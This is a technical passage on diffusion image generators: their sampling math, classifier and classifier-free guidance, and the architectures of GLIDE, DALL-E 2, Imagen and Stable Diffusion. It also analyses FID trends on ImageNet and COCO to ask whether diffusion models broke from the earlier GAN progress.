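To make a new image, the program draws an array of pure noise, x_1000, and repeats one calculation for every step from 1,000 down to 1:

x_(t−1) = (x_t − β_t / √(1 − a_t) · e(x_t, t)) / √(1 − β_t) + σ_t z

At each step, the program subtracts a small part of the predicted noise (about 2% at the first step), rescales the result and, except at the last step, adds a little fresh noise z. The size of the fresh noise, σ_t, can be set to √β_t. *Tackling the Generative Learning Trilemma with Denoising Diffusion GANs* (2021) gives an equivalent and perhaps more intuitive description, in which the model predicts the finished image and then samples a slightly less noisy version of the current image that is consistent with that prediction.

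The program works in small steps because its first guess is a blur. Pure noise could have come from any picture in the training data, so the guess with the smallest squared error is an average of them all. Each step rules out some of the possibilities and makes the next guess sharper. When Ho and colleagues looked at the guesses in order, the large features of the image appeared first and the details last.

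All these passes take time. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, estimated that generating 50,000 images with a leading diffusion model takes about five days on one Nvidia A100 processor, or nearly nine seconds per image. Training such a model took the equivalent of 150 to 1,000 days on one V100, an older processor.

Researchers soon found ways to take fewer steps. A sampler called DDIM can leave out the fresh noise, so each starting array leads to exactly one image, and it loses less quality when it skips steps. Dhariwal and Nichol used DDIM to match the FID of BigGAN-deep, the strongest GAN on ImageNet, with 25 passes per image. That was still 25 times as many passes as a GAN needs, although the networks differ in size.

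### From physics to photographs, 2015 to 2020

Diffusion models were six years old when OpenAI released GLIDE. Sohl-Dickstein, Weiss and colleagues published the first one in *Deep Unsupervised Learning using Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics* (2015), a year after the first GAN. They took from physics the idea of slowly destroying the structure in data and learning to reverse the process. If each step adds very little noise, the reverse step also follows a bell curve, so a network needs to estimate only its mean and covariance. This reduces the hard problem of learning a whole distribution to regression. They tested the model on a two-dimensional spiral, handwritten digits and small natural images, including pictures of bark. Five years later, Ho and colleagues wrote that, as far as they knew, nobody had shown that diffusion models could generate high-quality samples.

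Song and Ermon (2019), in *Generative Modeling by Estimating Gradients of the Data Distribution*, developed almost the same method from a different starting point. They trained a network to estimate the score, which is the gradient of the log-probability and points in the direction in which an image becomes more probable. A program can then start with random pixels and repeatedly change them in that direction, adding some noise along the way so that it doesn't always end at the same high-probability image. This procedure, called Langevin dynamics, fails on photographs in its plain form because almost all random arrays of pixels look nothing like a photograph. There is no training data near them, so the network's estimates there are poor.

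Plain Langevin dynamics can also sample clusters of data in the wrong proportions. Song and Ermon built a toy dataset with a fifth of the points in one cluster and the rest in another, far away. Even with exact scores, the program got the proportions wrong because it rarely crossed the empty space between the clusters. To address this, they added noise to the training data at several levels. Heavy noise spreads the data out and fills the gaps, so the program starts with heavy noise and moves to lighter noise as it approaches a finished image. On CIFAR-10, they reached an FID of 25.32 without adversarial training.

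Ho and colleagues then showed that the two methods are closely linked. Noise moves an image away from real ones, so the predicted noise, reversed and rescaled, is the score. They also used a U-Net, a network that shrinks the image through several resolutions and enlarges it again, with shortcuts between layers of the same size. Their FID of 3.17 was an eightfold improvement on Song and Ermon's from eleven months earlier.

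That was an enormous improvement for diffusion models, but the best score overall barely changed. A variant of StyleGAN2 from the same month scored 3.26 on CIFAR-10, and 2.67 when it also received class labels. On photographs of churches at 256 pixels, Ho and colleagues' FID was 7.89, about twice StyleGAN2's 3.86. In June 2020, diffusion models had caught up with GANs on tiny pictures but were still behind on larger ones.

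### Classifier guidance

GANs could trade variety for quality with the truncation trick, but diffusion models had no working equivalent. The obvious substitute, using less noise during sampling, gave blurry images. Dhariwal and Nichol suspected that this explained part of the gap between diffusion models and GANs, and that the rest came from years of refinement of GAN architectures. They improved the U-Net, partly with components from BigGAN, and developed classifier guidance to give diffusion models the same trade-off.

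This technique uses a separate classifier, trained on noisy images, to steer each denoising step towards a class y. Suppose the next image x follows a bell curve with mean μ and covariance Σ. By Bayes' rule, the probability of x given the class is proportional to the model's probability for x times the classifier's probability that x shows y. In logarithms, the product becomes a sum:

log p(x | y) = −½ (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) + log p(y | x) + constant

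The step is small, so x lands close to μ, and over that short distance a straight line is a good approximation to the classifier's term. The slope of the line is the gradient g, which points in the direction in which the classifier's log-probability for y rises fastest. Replacing log p(y | x) with (x − μ)·g and completing the square gives

log p(x | y) ≈ −½ (x − μ − Σg)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ − Σg) + constant

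This is the same bell curve with its mean moved from μ to μ + Σg, so the program samples as before, but around a slightly different point. Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues had already shown in 2015 that one can multiply a diffusion model by a second function in this way. Dhariwal and Nichol multiplied the shift by a guidance scale s, so the mean becomes μ + sΣg. With a mean of 0.10, a variance of 0.01 and a gradient of 4, a scale of 1 moves the mean to 0.14, and a scale of 5 moves it to 0.30.

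A scale of s has roughly the effect of raising the classifier's probability to the power s. Suppose the model considers two images equally likely, and the classifier gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.45 of showing a dog. At a scale of 1, the program draws the first image twice as often as the second, and at a scale of 3, eight times as often. The pictures become easier to recognise but less varied, as unusual dogs almost disappear.

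Google's Jonathan Ho and Tim Salimans had two objections to classifier guidance. First, engineers had to train an extra classifier on noisy images and usually couldn't use an existing one. Second, some of the measured improvement might come from exploiting the FID metric, which relies on a classifier's features, because following a classifier's gradient is also how an attacker alters an image to fool a classifier.

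### Classifier-free guidance

Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, showed how to do without the classifier. A workshop version of the paper had appeared in 2021, early enough for OpenAI to use the method in GLIDE. During training, the program sometimes replaces the label or caption with an empty one, so that a single network learns to predict noise both with and without it. When generating an image, the program asks for both predictions at every step and combines them:

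e = e_uncond + s (e_cond − e_uncond)

Suppose that, for one pixel, the network predicts noise of 0.2 without the caption and 0.5 with it, so the caption raises the prediction by 0.3. At a scale of 1, the formula returns 0.5. At a scale of 3, it returns 0.2 + 3 × 0.3 = 1.1, more than twice what the network predicted with the caption. Guidance therefore exaggerates whatever difference the caption makes. Each step needs two predictions, which roughly doubles the computation needed for sampling. Papers number the scale differently, and the w in Ho and Salimans' formula equals the scale used here minus 1.

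The formula comes from the same use of Bayes' rule. Any model that gives the probability of an image with and without a caption implicitly defines a classifier, because p(c | x) is proportional to p(x | c) / p(x). The gradient of that classifier's log-probability is the score with the caption minus the score without it. A score is a noise prediction with its sign reversed and its length rescaled, so the classifier's gradient corresponds to the difference e_cond − e_uncond. Ho and Salimans point out that this holds only for exact scores. The difference between two imperfect predictions needn't be the gradient of any classifier, so the derivation motivates the method but doesn't prove it will work.

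Ho and Salimans found that classifier-free guidance gives a trade-off between quality and variety similar to that of classifier guidance, so fooling a classifier can't be the whole explanation for the earlier gains. *Generative Models* (2026) explains why classifier-free guidance usually gives better pictures. A classifier can label an image correctly from a small part of it, so its gradient may improve the dog's ears and nothing else, whereas a diffusion model has to account for the whole image.

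Ordinary classifiers can't guide a diffusion model toward arbitrary captions, because they don't have a category for every possible sentence. Crowson instead guided diffusion models with the public version of CLIP, which had been trained only on clean images. For *GLIDE*, Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues (2021) trained a version of CLIP on noisy images and used the gradient of its score for how well image and caption match in place of a classifier's gradient. Human evaluators preferred classifier-free guidance to guidance with this retrained CLIP, both for realism and for fit to the caption.

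### Overshoot and dynamic thresholding

High guidance scales improve the fit to the caption, but they can push pixel values out of range. Suppose the pixel in the last example has a noisy value of −0.1 at step 250. Solving the mixing formula for the clean pixel gives −0.33 for the prediction without the caption, −0.62 for the prediction with it, and (−0.1 − 0.69 × 1.1) / 0.72 ≈ −1.19 for the guided prediction. No training image contains a value that low, because the minimum is −1, which is black.

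In *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding*, the Imagen paper, Saharia, Chan and colleagues (2022) attributed the garish, unnatural colours produced by strong guidance to this error. The error also compounds, because the next step starts from an image unlike anything in the training data, which makes the network's prediction less reliable. Sometimes the process broke down completely.

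One remedy is static thresholding, which sets every value above 1 to 1 and every value below −1 to −1. Saharia and colleagues found this essential at high scales, where sampling without it could produce a blank image. But it destroys detail in bright and dark areas. If three neighbouring pixels have predicted values of 1.1, 1.3 and 1.5, they all become 1, and the differences between them are lost.

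Saharia and colleagues introduced dynamic thresholding, which sets a new limit at each step. The program measures each pixel's distance from zero and uses a chosen percentile of those distances as the limit. If the limit is above 1, the program clips the image to it and then divides every pixel by it. With a limit of 1.5, the three pixels become 0.73, 0.87 and 1, so the texture survives. The division also moves the whole image towards the middle of the range, so a pixel at 0.6 drops to 0.4. Saharia and colleagues reported more realistic pictures and a closer fit to the prompt, especially at very high guidance scales.

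This mattered for Imagen because the model depended heavily on guidance to follow its prompts. The technique takes only a few lines of code and no retraining. If it accounts for some of Imagen's improvement, that part came from a better way of running a trained model.

### Four ways to build the system

GLIDE, DALL-E 2, Imagen and Stable Diffusion use the same denoising process but differ in their text encoders and in how they produce the full-size image. All four first lay out the image on a 64-by-64 grid, because denoising a large image directly would take too much computation.

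| System | Where the text representation comes from | First grid | Route to the final size |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLIDE | A text encoder trained with the image model | 64 × 64 pixels | One diffusion upsampler, to 256 |
| DALL-E 2 | A predicted CLIP image embedding, plus an encoder like GLIDE's | 64 × 64 pixels | Two diffusion upsamplers, to 256 and 1,024 |
| Imagen | A frozen language model, T5-XXL | 64 × 64 pixels | Two diffusion upsamplers, to 256 and 1,024 |
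| Stable Diffusion | CLIP's frozen text encoder | 64 × 64 compressed positions | One pass through a decoder, to 512 |

An upsampler is another diffusion model that takes the small picture and its own noise as input and learns to fill in the detail. Making a small picture first and then adding detail resembles the approach of Progressive GAN.

GLIDE is the simplest of the four. Nichol and colleagues took Dhariwal and Nichol's network for 64-pixel ImageNet pictures, widened it to 2.3 billion parameters and added a text encoder with 1.2 billion parameters. The encoder is a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, and it turns each token of the caption into a list of numbers. The last token's list replaces the class label used in the older network. The full set of lists also feeds into each of the image network's attention layers, which let one part of the data draw on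 information from another.

After the main training run, Nichol and colleagues trained GLIDE further with 20% of the captions blank so that they could use classifier-free guidance. They reported that training was stable even at half the usual numerical precision. GLIDE used the same dataset as DALL-E and about the same amount of computation, so the two allow an unusually clean comparison between a diffusion model and an autoregressive model.

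### DALL-E 2

DALL-E 2 first chooses what the picture should contain and then draws it, as *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues, 2022) describes. A network called the prior takes the caption and predicts the CLIP image embedding of a picture that would fit it. This embedding is the list of numbers that CLIP computes for a picture. A second network, the decoder, draws a picture from that embedding.

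The prior had two versions. The autoregressive one compressed the 1,024 numbers in a CLIP embedding to 319, rounded each to one of 1,024 levels and predicted them in sequence. The other was itself a diffusion model, which started with a noisy embedding and cleaned it up. The diffusion version performed better with less training computation. Ho and colleagues' model predicted the noise, but this one predicted the clean embedding directly because that worked better. For each caption, it generates two embeddings, and the program keeps the one that better matches the text.

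DALL-E 2's decoder is a modified GLIDE. It receives the embedding as four extra tokens next to the caption. During training, the embedding was blanked 10% of the time and the caption 50% of the time. DALL-E 2 was therefore a direct extension of GLIDE, with a new first stage and a second upsampler.

Ramesh and colleagues used smaller models to test whether a prior, which predicts a CLIP image embedding from the caption, works better than using CLIP's text embedding directly. Feeding the text embedding into a decoder trained on image embeddings gave an FID of 16.55. A decoder trained on text embeddings from the start scored 9.16, and the full system with a prior scored 7.99. In side-by-side comparisons, people preferred the full system to the text-embedding decoder 57.0% of the time for realism and 53.1% for caption similarity (both ±3.1 points). The prior therefore improved realism modestly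 and made little or no difference to how well the images matched their captions.

The embedding captures more than CLIP's own classifications suggest. Ramesh and colleagues took a picture of an apple with a paper label reading "iPod", which CLIP classified as an iPod with 99.98% confidence. The decoder, given the picture's embedding, still drew apples and never an iPod. But CLIP is poor at recording which property belongs to which object, and a model needs this information to put a red cube on a blue one. Ramesh and colleagues also gave the decoder the caption, hoping to correct this, but it helped little.

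### Imagen

Imagen has no prior and doesn't use CLIP. Its text encoder is T5-XXL, a large language model from Google trained only on text. Saharia and colleagues kept its weights fixed while they trained the image models, so they could run every caption through it once, in advance, adding almost no computation to the main training run. In their tests, CLIP's encoder did about as well on simple COCO captions, but on a set of harder prompts, people preferred the pictures made with T5-XXL. The researchers credit much of Imagen's quality to the size of this encoder.

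The image network reads the caption through cross-attention:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Each position in the picture produces a query, a list of d numbers that forms one row of Q. Each token of the caption produces a key and a value, which form one row of K and one row of V. The closer a query is to a key, the higher their score. The softmax function turns these scores into weights that add up to 1, and the position receives the weighted average of the values. In a caption with only two tokens, "red" and "cube", scores of 2 and 0 would give weights of 0.88 and 0.12. Different positions can give different weights to the same words, so "red" can affect one part of the picture much more than another, which a single embedding for the whole caption doesn't allow so directly.

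A base model with 2 billion parameters generates the 64-pixel picture, and two smaller models enlarge it to 256 and then 1,024 pixels. An upsampler trained only on perfect small pictures would handle the flaws in generated ones poorly. Saharia and colleagues therefore added random amounts of noise to the small pictures during training and gave the upsampler the noise level as an input. They found this critical to image quality.

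Ramesh and colleagues found no benefit from giving the caption to DALL-E 2's upsamplers and left it out, while Saharia and colleagues kept cross-attention to the text in both of Imagen's upsamplers and called it critical. The two systems differ in too many other ways to show who was right, and perhaps each finding held for its own design.

### Stable Diffusion and the compressed space

Ho and colleagues had noticed that most of the information in a digital image describes detail that nobody can see, yet a diffusion model working on pixels has to process all of it at every step. Rombach and colleagues, who developed the method behind Stable Diffusion, addressed this with latent diffusion, which removes that detail before the diffusion process begins.

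Engineers first train an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which the encoder compresses an image and the decoder reconstructs it. The diffusion model then trains only on the compressed version, called the latent. Its loss is the same squared error as before, with the noise added to the latent instead of to the pixels. To make a picture, the program denoises a random latent in many steps and runs the decoder once at the end. Because the autoencoder doesn't depend on the later task, engineers can train it once and reuse it for many diffusion models.

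The compression factor f is the ratio of the image's width to the latent's. Rombach and colleagues tested factors from 1 (no compression) to 32. If the factor is too low, the diffusion model still spends computation on detail people can't see, and if it is too high, the autoencoder loses visible detail that the diffusion model can't restore. Earlier autoregressive models needed heavy compression because each extra token added computation. A U-Net handles large grids more efficiently, so latent diffusion could compress less and keep more of the picture.

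Stable Diffusion shrinks each side of the image by a factor of 8. A 512 by 512 pixel image has three colour values per pixel, or 786,432 numbers. Its latent has 64 by 64 positions with four values each, or 16,384 numbers, which is 48 times fewer. The computation in a convolutional layer grows with the number of positions, so the same layer needs about 1/64 of the computation per step. The reduction for the whole system is smaller, since engineers can use a larger network and the decoder adds some computation at the end.

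DALL-E 2 and Imagen also avoid most of the computation of full-size denoising, by generating the first image at 64×64 pixels. But they then need two more diffusion models to enlarge it, each running for many steps on larger grids, while Stable Diffusion needs only a single pass through its decoder. This reduction in computation was a major reason Stable Diffusion could run on a home computer.

Stable Diffusion's autoencoder is still trained partly like a GAN. A squared-error loss on pixels gives blurry reconstructions, so Rombach and colleagues added a discriminator that classifies small patches of the image as real or reconstructed. This adversarial training only sharpens the reconstructions. The diffusion model, which is trained on a fixed target, does the harder task: it determines what the picture shows.

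### What current models have kept

Published designs from 2025 keep the compressed space and much of the denoising process. Qwen-Image (Alibaba, August 2025) and FLUX.2 (the German company Black Forest Labs, November 2025) both denoise the latent of an autoencoder. They use transformers instead of a U-Net, and their text encoders, which are trained on both language and images, are much larger than the CLIP encoder in Stable Diffusion. Both are trained with flow matching, which is still regression on a fixed target, but the target is the difference between noise and image instead of the noise alone.

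Classifier-free guidance is still standard, although some models learn to imitate its effect in a single prediction, which avoids doubling the computation. Dynamic thresholding is little use in a compressed space, because the values there have no fixed limits, whereas pixel values are limited by black and white. OpenAI dropped DALL-E 2's prior and decoder when it returned to an autoregressive model. Most of the companies behind the leading closed models of 2026 have published too little about their architectures to show which of these parts they still use.

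## When did diffusion models overtake GANs on ImageNet, and by how much?

Diffusion models first beat the best GAN on ImageNet at 256 by 256 pixels in May 2021, when Dhariwal and Nichol combined guidance with an improved network. In the standard test, a model generates 50,000 images in categories chosen at random from ImageNet's 1,000, and researchers compute the images' FID against the training photographs. ImageNet is better than face datasets for detecting a trend break, because its categories range from ostriches to cheeseburgers and laboratories had competed on it for years. Christiano's argument implies smooth progress on this kind of benchmark, so a large jump would count against it.

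### BigGAN and the GAN record

GANs improved quickly on ImageNet during 2018. At 128 by 128 pixels, SN-GAN scored 27.62 in February and SA-GAN reached 18.65 in May. In September, *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis* (Brock, Donahue and Simonyan, 2018) introduced BigGAN, which scored 8.7.

Most of BigGAN's improvement over SA-GAN came from larger batches and wider layers. Raising the number of images in each training batch from 256 to 2,048 cut the FID from 18.65 to 12.39. Making the layers 50% wider lowered it to 9.54, and three smaller changes lowered it to 8.51. The researchers suspected that larger batches helped because each one covered more of the variety in the data.

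Larger networks were also less stable. The SA-GAN baseline trained for a million steps, but the wider network collapsed after about 300,000, so the researchers scored copies saved just before the collapse. A strong penalty on the discriminator could prevent the collapse, but it lowered the Inception Score, another automatic measure of quality, by 45%. BigGAN also struggled with crowds, though it drew dogs well because they are common in ImageNet and easy to recognise by texture.

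BigGAN scored 8.7 at 256 pixels. A later version of the paper added BigGAN-deep, which scored 6.9 with four times as many layers but fewer parameters. Dhariwal and Nichol still called BigGAN-deep the state of the art at that size in 2021. At 128 pixels, GANs had improved further by December 2019, when LOGAN, a refinement of BigGAN-deep, scored 3.36.

### The crossing in May 2021

Diffusion models were far behind GANs at the start of 2021. OpenAI's improved DDPM scored an FID of 12.26 in February and Google's SR3 scored 11.30 in April, even though both used a second diffusion model to enlarge a small image. The table compares them with BigGAN-deep and the models of May 2021, all at 256 pixels. Precision estimates the share of generated images that resemble real ones, and recall measures variety, as it did for StyleGAN2.

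| Model | FID | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigGAN-deep | 6.95 | 0.87 | 0.28 |
| Improved DDPM | 12.26 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| SR3 | 11.30 | not reported | not reported |
| New network, no guidance | 10.94 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| New network with upsampling | 7.49 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| New network with guidance | 4.59 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| New network with both | 3.94 | 0.83 | 0.53 |

Diffusion beat BigGAN-deep only with guidance, but the new network contributed nearly as much to diffusion's progress. The new network with upsampling is the fairest comparison with improved DDPM, because both work in two stages. Its FID was 39% lower than improved DDPM's, and adding guidance cut that by another 47%. Differences in model size or training may explain part of the 39% reduction.

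Raising the guidance scale from 1 to 10 increased precision to 0.88, but it lowered recall to 0.32 and worsened the FID to 9.11. At the higher scale, the diffusion model had almost the same balance of quality and variety as BigGAN-deep, with a worse FID. Diffusion's lead came from settings that kept more variety.

Small differences in software can change the FID, so Dhariwal and Nichol recomputed competing models' scores with a single codebase wherever a model or its images were public. Recomputing barely changed BigGAN-deep's score at 256 pixels, but raised it from 5.7 to 6.02 at 128 pixels. For SR3 and LOGAN, they had to use the published scores. Guided diffusion scored 2.97 at 128 pixels, only 0.39 better than LOGAN. That lead over the best GAN at that size was too small to be certain, since recomputing had changed BigGAN-deep's score by nearly as much.

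The size of the lead also depended on upsampling. At 512 pixels, the diffusion model with guidance alone scored 7.72, compared with 8.43 for BigGAN-deep, and adding upsampling lowered the diffusion model's score to 3.85.

Diffusion models also beat GANs on LSUN, where each model was trained on a single subject. Their FID, where lower is better, was 1.90 on bedrooms against StyleGAN's 2.35, 2.57 on horses against StyleGAN2's 3.84, and 5.57 on cats against StyleGAN2's 7.25. These diffusion models used neither class labels nor guidance, so the improved network was enough to put them ahead.

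### How large was the step?

The drop from 6.95 to 4.59 is 34%, or 43% for the version with upsampling. BigGAN had appeared 32 months earlier, so the improvement was about 14% or 19% a year. The true rates are slightly higher, because BigGAN-deep came somewhat later than the original BigGAN, but they are still well below the 38% a year at which GANs had improved on FFHQ's faces.

It is hard to convert the step at 256 pixels into years of earlier progress because the only earlier GAN scores in this series, for BigGAN and BigGAN-deep, come from a single paper. Guided diffusion would be five years ahead of the trend if FID had previously been falling by only about 5% a year, or 7% for the version with upsampling. Even the slowest GAN series in the earlier table, LSUN churches, fell by 8% a year. At that rate, the new models would have been roughly two to four years ahead.

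At 128 pixels, the best score fell by about 68% a year from SN-GAN to LOGAN. At that pace, going from LOGAN's 3.36 to guided diffusion's 2.97 would have taken about six weeks, but it took 17 months. If the trend is measured from BigGAN instead, the rate is 53% a year, and guided diffusion still arrived more than a year later than that rate predicts.

Results on LSUN are mixed. On cats, diffusion's gain over StyleGAN2 equaled about 15 months of progress at the rate from StyleGAN to StyleGAN2. It came 17 months after StyleGAN2, so it was roughly on schedule. On horses, where GANs had improved more slowly, the gain equaled about 3.6 years of progress and came about two years early. Each rate is based on a single pair of models, so neither result is strong evidence.

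The best argument for a jump is that progress at 256 pixels had stalled. If BigGAN-deep's score was still the record in April 2021, the trend since 2018 was flat, and any sizeable improvement would look like a break. AI Impacts' method subtracts the years that passed during a stall, so most of this gain would count as catching up with the earlier trend.

The stall may also be smaller than it looks, because Dhariwal and Nichol list no score for LOGAN at 256 pixels. If LOGAN had improved on BigGAN-deep by the same proportion at 256 pixels as at 128, it would have scored about 4, close to the best diffusion result of May 2021. This is only a guess, since methods don't always work equally well at larger sizes.

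The best score for a diffusion model fell 68% in three months, from 12.26 in February to 3.94 in May. The record across all methods improved much less.

### More variety, similar realism

Recall rose from 0.28 for BigGAN-deep to 0.52 for guided diffusion, a larger change than the FID suggests. Dhariwal and Nichol judged the two models' images similar in perceptual quality, but the diffusion model's samples included kinds of picture that BigGAN-deep's lacked, such as close-ups of ostrich heads, single flamingos, cheeseburgers from different angles, and a tench (a freshwater fish) with no person holding it.

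Independent ratings support that judgement. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Image Synthesis with GANs*, asked 100 people to assess the photorealism of randomly generated images. BigGAN-deep scored 55%, guided diffusion 57% and the same diffusion network without guidance 45%. The two-point difference is too small to show that guided diffusion was more realistic than BigGAN-deep. People rating one image at a time can't notice what kinds of image a model never makes, so the ratings would miss the gain in variety.

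### A GAN takes the lead back

Cascaded diffusion, a Google system from 2021, also beat BigGAN-deep, scoring 4.88 without a classifier to guide it. It generates a small image and passes it through a chain of diffusion models that enlarge it.

GANs regained the lead in February 2022. *StyleGAN-XL* (Sauer, Schwarz and Geiger, 2022) reported an FID of 2.30, against 3.94 for guided diffusion with upsampling. Recall was equal at 0.53, but diffusion had slightly higher precision, 0.83 to 0.78.

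This was surprising because earlier StyleGANs had done badly on ImageNet. StyleGAN2 scored 49.20 at 256 pixels, and some researchers suspected that its design couldn't handle such varied images. Sauer and colleagues blamed the training method instead. In their version, the discriminator receives features from pretrained image-recognition networks rather than raw pixels, which makes training faster and more stable.

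They tested each change in short training runs at 128 pixels. The pretrained features, together with a shorter list of random input numbers, lowered the FID from 53.57 to 22.98. At first the model generated nearly the same picture every time within a category, with a recall of 0.004. Giving it pretrained descriptions of the categories raised recall to 0.15. Adding a second recognition network with a different architecture later lowered the FID from 19.51 to 12.43. They also brought back progressive growing and borrowed classifier guidance from diffusion models, but applied it during training instead of sampling.

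StyleGAN-XL also took less compute to train. At 512 pixels, it needed the equivalent of 400 days on one V100 processor to match guided diffusion, which had taken 1,914 days, though StyleGAN-XL had the benefit of the pretrained networks.

Those networks may give StyleGAN-XL an unfair advantage on FID, which also relies on a network trained to recognise ImageNet's categories. Sauer and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with features from an untrained network, and StyleGAN-XL still scored better, with 7.06 against 11.86 (lower is better). It also did better in the human ratings, receiving 67% for photorealism, ten points more than guided diffusion.

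StyleGAN-XL cut the best score by 42% in nine months. Diffusion had improved on BigGAN-deep by almost the same proportion, but after 32 months. When OpenAI presented DALL-E 2 and Google presented Imagen in the spring of 2022, a GAN had the lowest score in this series. Diffusion therefore had no lasting lead on ImageNet that could explain why text-to-image developers chose it.

### From DiT to 2026

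Diffusion models caught up with GANs again in December 2022, when DiT reached an FID of 2.27, practically the same as StyleGAN-XL's 2.30. People also rated the two models' images as equally realistic. DiT replaces the U-Net with a transformer and works in the compressed space that Stable Diffusion uses. However, it had 675 million parameters, while StyleGAN-XL had 166 million.

Work on GANs continued but no longer set the records. R3GAN, a simplified GAN from 2025, was meant as a modern baseline for further research. Its developers tested it on ImageNet only at 32 and 64 pixels, so there is no score to compare at 256 pixels.

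Most of the later improvement came from diffusion and the closely related flow matching. Xu and Wang (2026), in *An End-to-End Latent-Rollout Approach*, list a score of 1.42 for REPA, which aligns a diffusion transformer's internal features with those of a pretrained recognition network. They list 1.12 for its successor, REPA-E, and 0.97 for GenFirst, from August 2026. Models that work directly on pixels, as guided diffusion did, have somewhat higher (worse) scores. *Pixel-Space Diffusion via Observation Operators* (2026) reports 1.52 and claims that this is the best score among them.

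Researchers have also started to combine diffusion models with GANs. Xu and Wang trained a three-step generator to imitate a diffusion model, which gave an FID of 5.23. They then trained it as a GAN, against a discriminator, using the generator loss that Goodfellow and colleagues proposed in 2014, and the FID fell to 1.11.

Scores this low are hard to interpret. *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (Yang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) reports an FID of 1.68 for real photographs from ImageNet's validation set. Several generators now score better than that, yet people still preferred the real photographs to images from the best generator in the study. The paper also reports an FID of 0.72 for a model trained directly to minimize FID, which makes the score a poor guide to how much the images improved.

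Excluding models trained on the formula, a line from BigGAN-deep in September 2018 to GenFirst in August 2026 falls by 22% a year.

| Date | Model | Family | Actual FID | FID on the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2018 | BigGAN-deep | GAN | 6.95 | 6.95 |
| May 2021 | Guided diffusion with upsampling | Diffusion | 3.94 | 3.58 |
| February 2022 | StyleGAN-XL | GAN | 2.30 | 2.97 |
| December 2022 | DiT | Diffusion | 2.27 | 2.42 |
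| October 2024 | REPA | Diffusion | 1.42 | 1.53 |
| April 2025 | REPA-E | Diffusion | 1.12 | 1.35 |
| August 2026 | GenFirst | Diffusion | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Nobody could have drawn this line in 2021, because it includes later results, and its last few points are below the score of real photographs. Ending the line at DiT leaves those points out and gives almost the same rate, 23% a year. When guided diffusion overtook BigGAN-deep, it was about half a year behind either line. The series therefore shows a change of method without a clear jump in score. StyleGAN-XL is the furthest ahead of the longer line, by about a year.

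## Did scores on the COCO caption benchmark break from their trend?

The ImageNet record passed from GANs to diffusion models without a clear jump. On COCO, the usual test for models that generate images from text, the best FID improved sharply twice, but neither improvement came from a diffusion model. In January 2021, a GAN called XMC-GAN cut the record by more than half. In June 2022, Parti, Google's autoregressive model, did the same after extra training on COCO. Among diffusion models, DALL-E 2 never held the overall record, and Imagen improved it by only 4%. Both were unusual in not having trained on COCO.

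### Trained and zero-shot scores

The version of COCO that GAN researchers used has about 80,000 photographs for training and 40,000 for testing, with five captions each. A model trained on the first set learns what COCO pictures look like, mostly everyday scenes with several objects, which directly improves its FID score. A zero-shot model has to match that mix of pictures from the captions alone, so its scores need a separate column.

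| First public | Model | Family | FID, trained on COCO | FID, zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | StackGAN | GAN | 74.05 | |
| November 2017 | AttnGAN | GAN | 35.49 | |
| April 2019 | DM-GAN | GAN | 32.64 | |
| August 2020 | DF-GAN | GAN | 21.42 | |
| January 2021 | XMC-GAN | GAN | 9.33 | |
| January 2021 | DALL-E | Autoregressive | | about 28 (17.89 in one table) |
| November 2021 | LAFITE | GAN | 8.12 | 26.94 |
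| December 2021 | GLIDE | Diffusion | | 12.24 |
| March 2022 | Make-A-Scene | Autoregressive | 7.55 | 11.84 |
| April 2022 | DALL-E 2 | Diffusion | | 10.39 |
| May 2022 | Imagen | Diffusion | | 7.27 |
| June 2022 | Parti | Autoregressive | 3.22 | 7.23 |

Most of these scores come from the comparison tables in the GLIDE, DALL-E 2 and Imagen papers, which agree on every model they share except DALL-E. Parti's two scores come from a review, *From paintbrush to pixel* (2023). The first two rows are later measurements. StackGAN's score comes from its successor's paper, *StackGAN++* (2017). *DM-GAN* (Zhu, Pan and colleagues, 2019) calculated AttnGAN's score from its released weights. Make-A-Scene's 11.84 is slightly stricter than the other zero-shot scores because it leaves out test photographs that resemble the training data.

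Researchers also measured the scores in the two columns differently. The test requires images of 256 by 256 pixels, but most COCO photographs are oblong. Nichol and colleagues point out that most earlier text-to-image researchers squeezed the photographs into squares, whereas OpenAI cropped them. For DALL-E, OpenAI also generated 512 images per caption and kept the one that CLIP rated best. The scores for GLIDE and Imagen did not involve this selection. Developers also tuned the guidance scale to the test. GLIDE's score of 12.24 uses a scale of 1.5, but Nichol and colleagues used 3.0 for the images they showed to human raters.

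A "zero-shot" model may still have seen some of the test pictures in training. About 21% of COCO's validation photographs were in DALL-E's training data, though without their COCO captions. Leaving these photographs out of the test made no significant difference to DALL-E's score. It raised GLIDE's from 12.24 to 12.89, but most of that increase may come from having fewer photographs to compare. The overlap is therefore a minor problem, since its effect on scores is much smaller than the gaps between models in the table.

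### What each GAN added

The first text-to-image GANs, in 2016, gave both networks a numerical summary of the caption. StackGAN split the work between two GANs, one that generated a small image and one that refined it. Its successor, StackGAN-v2, cut the FID on a set of bird photographs from 51.89 to 15.30, but its FID on COCO's scenes was 81.59, worse than StackGAN's.

*AttnGAN* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2017), presented a year after StackGAN, let each region of the picture draw on the most relevant words instead of on one summary of the sentence. Refinement can't do much for a bad first sketch, and DM-GAN addressed this weakness. It stored the caption's words in a memory, weighted them by how much they mattered for the current sketch, and read from that memory while adding detail.

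Tao, Tang and colleagues (2020), in *DF-GAN*, replaced the stack of generators with a single one. They argued that stacked generators produce pictures that look like a fuzzy shape with some details laid on top. DF-GAN's generator produces the full-size image directly, using the caption to rescale and shift the image features at every resolution along the way. The discriminator is also trained to reject real photographs paired with the wrong caption, so the generated images have to match the text as well as look real.

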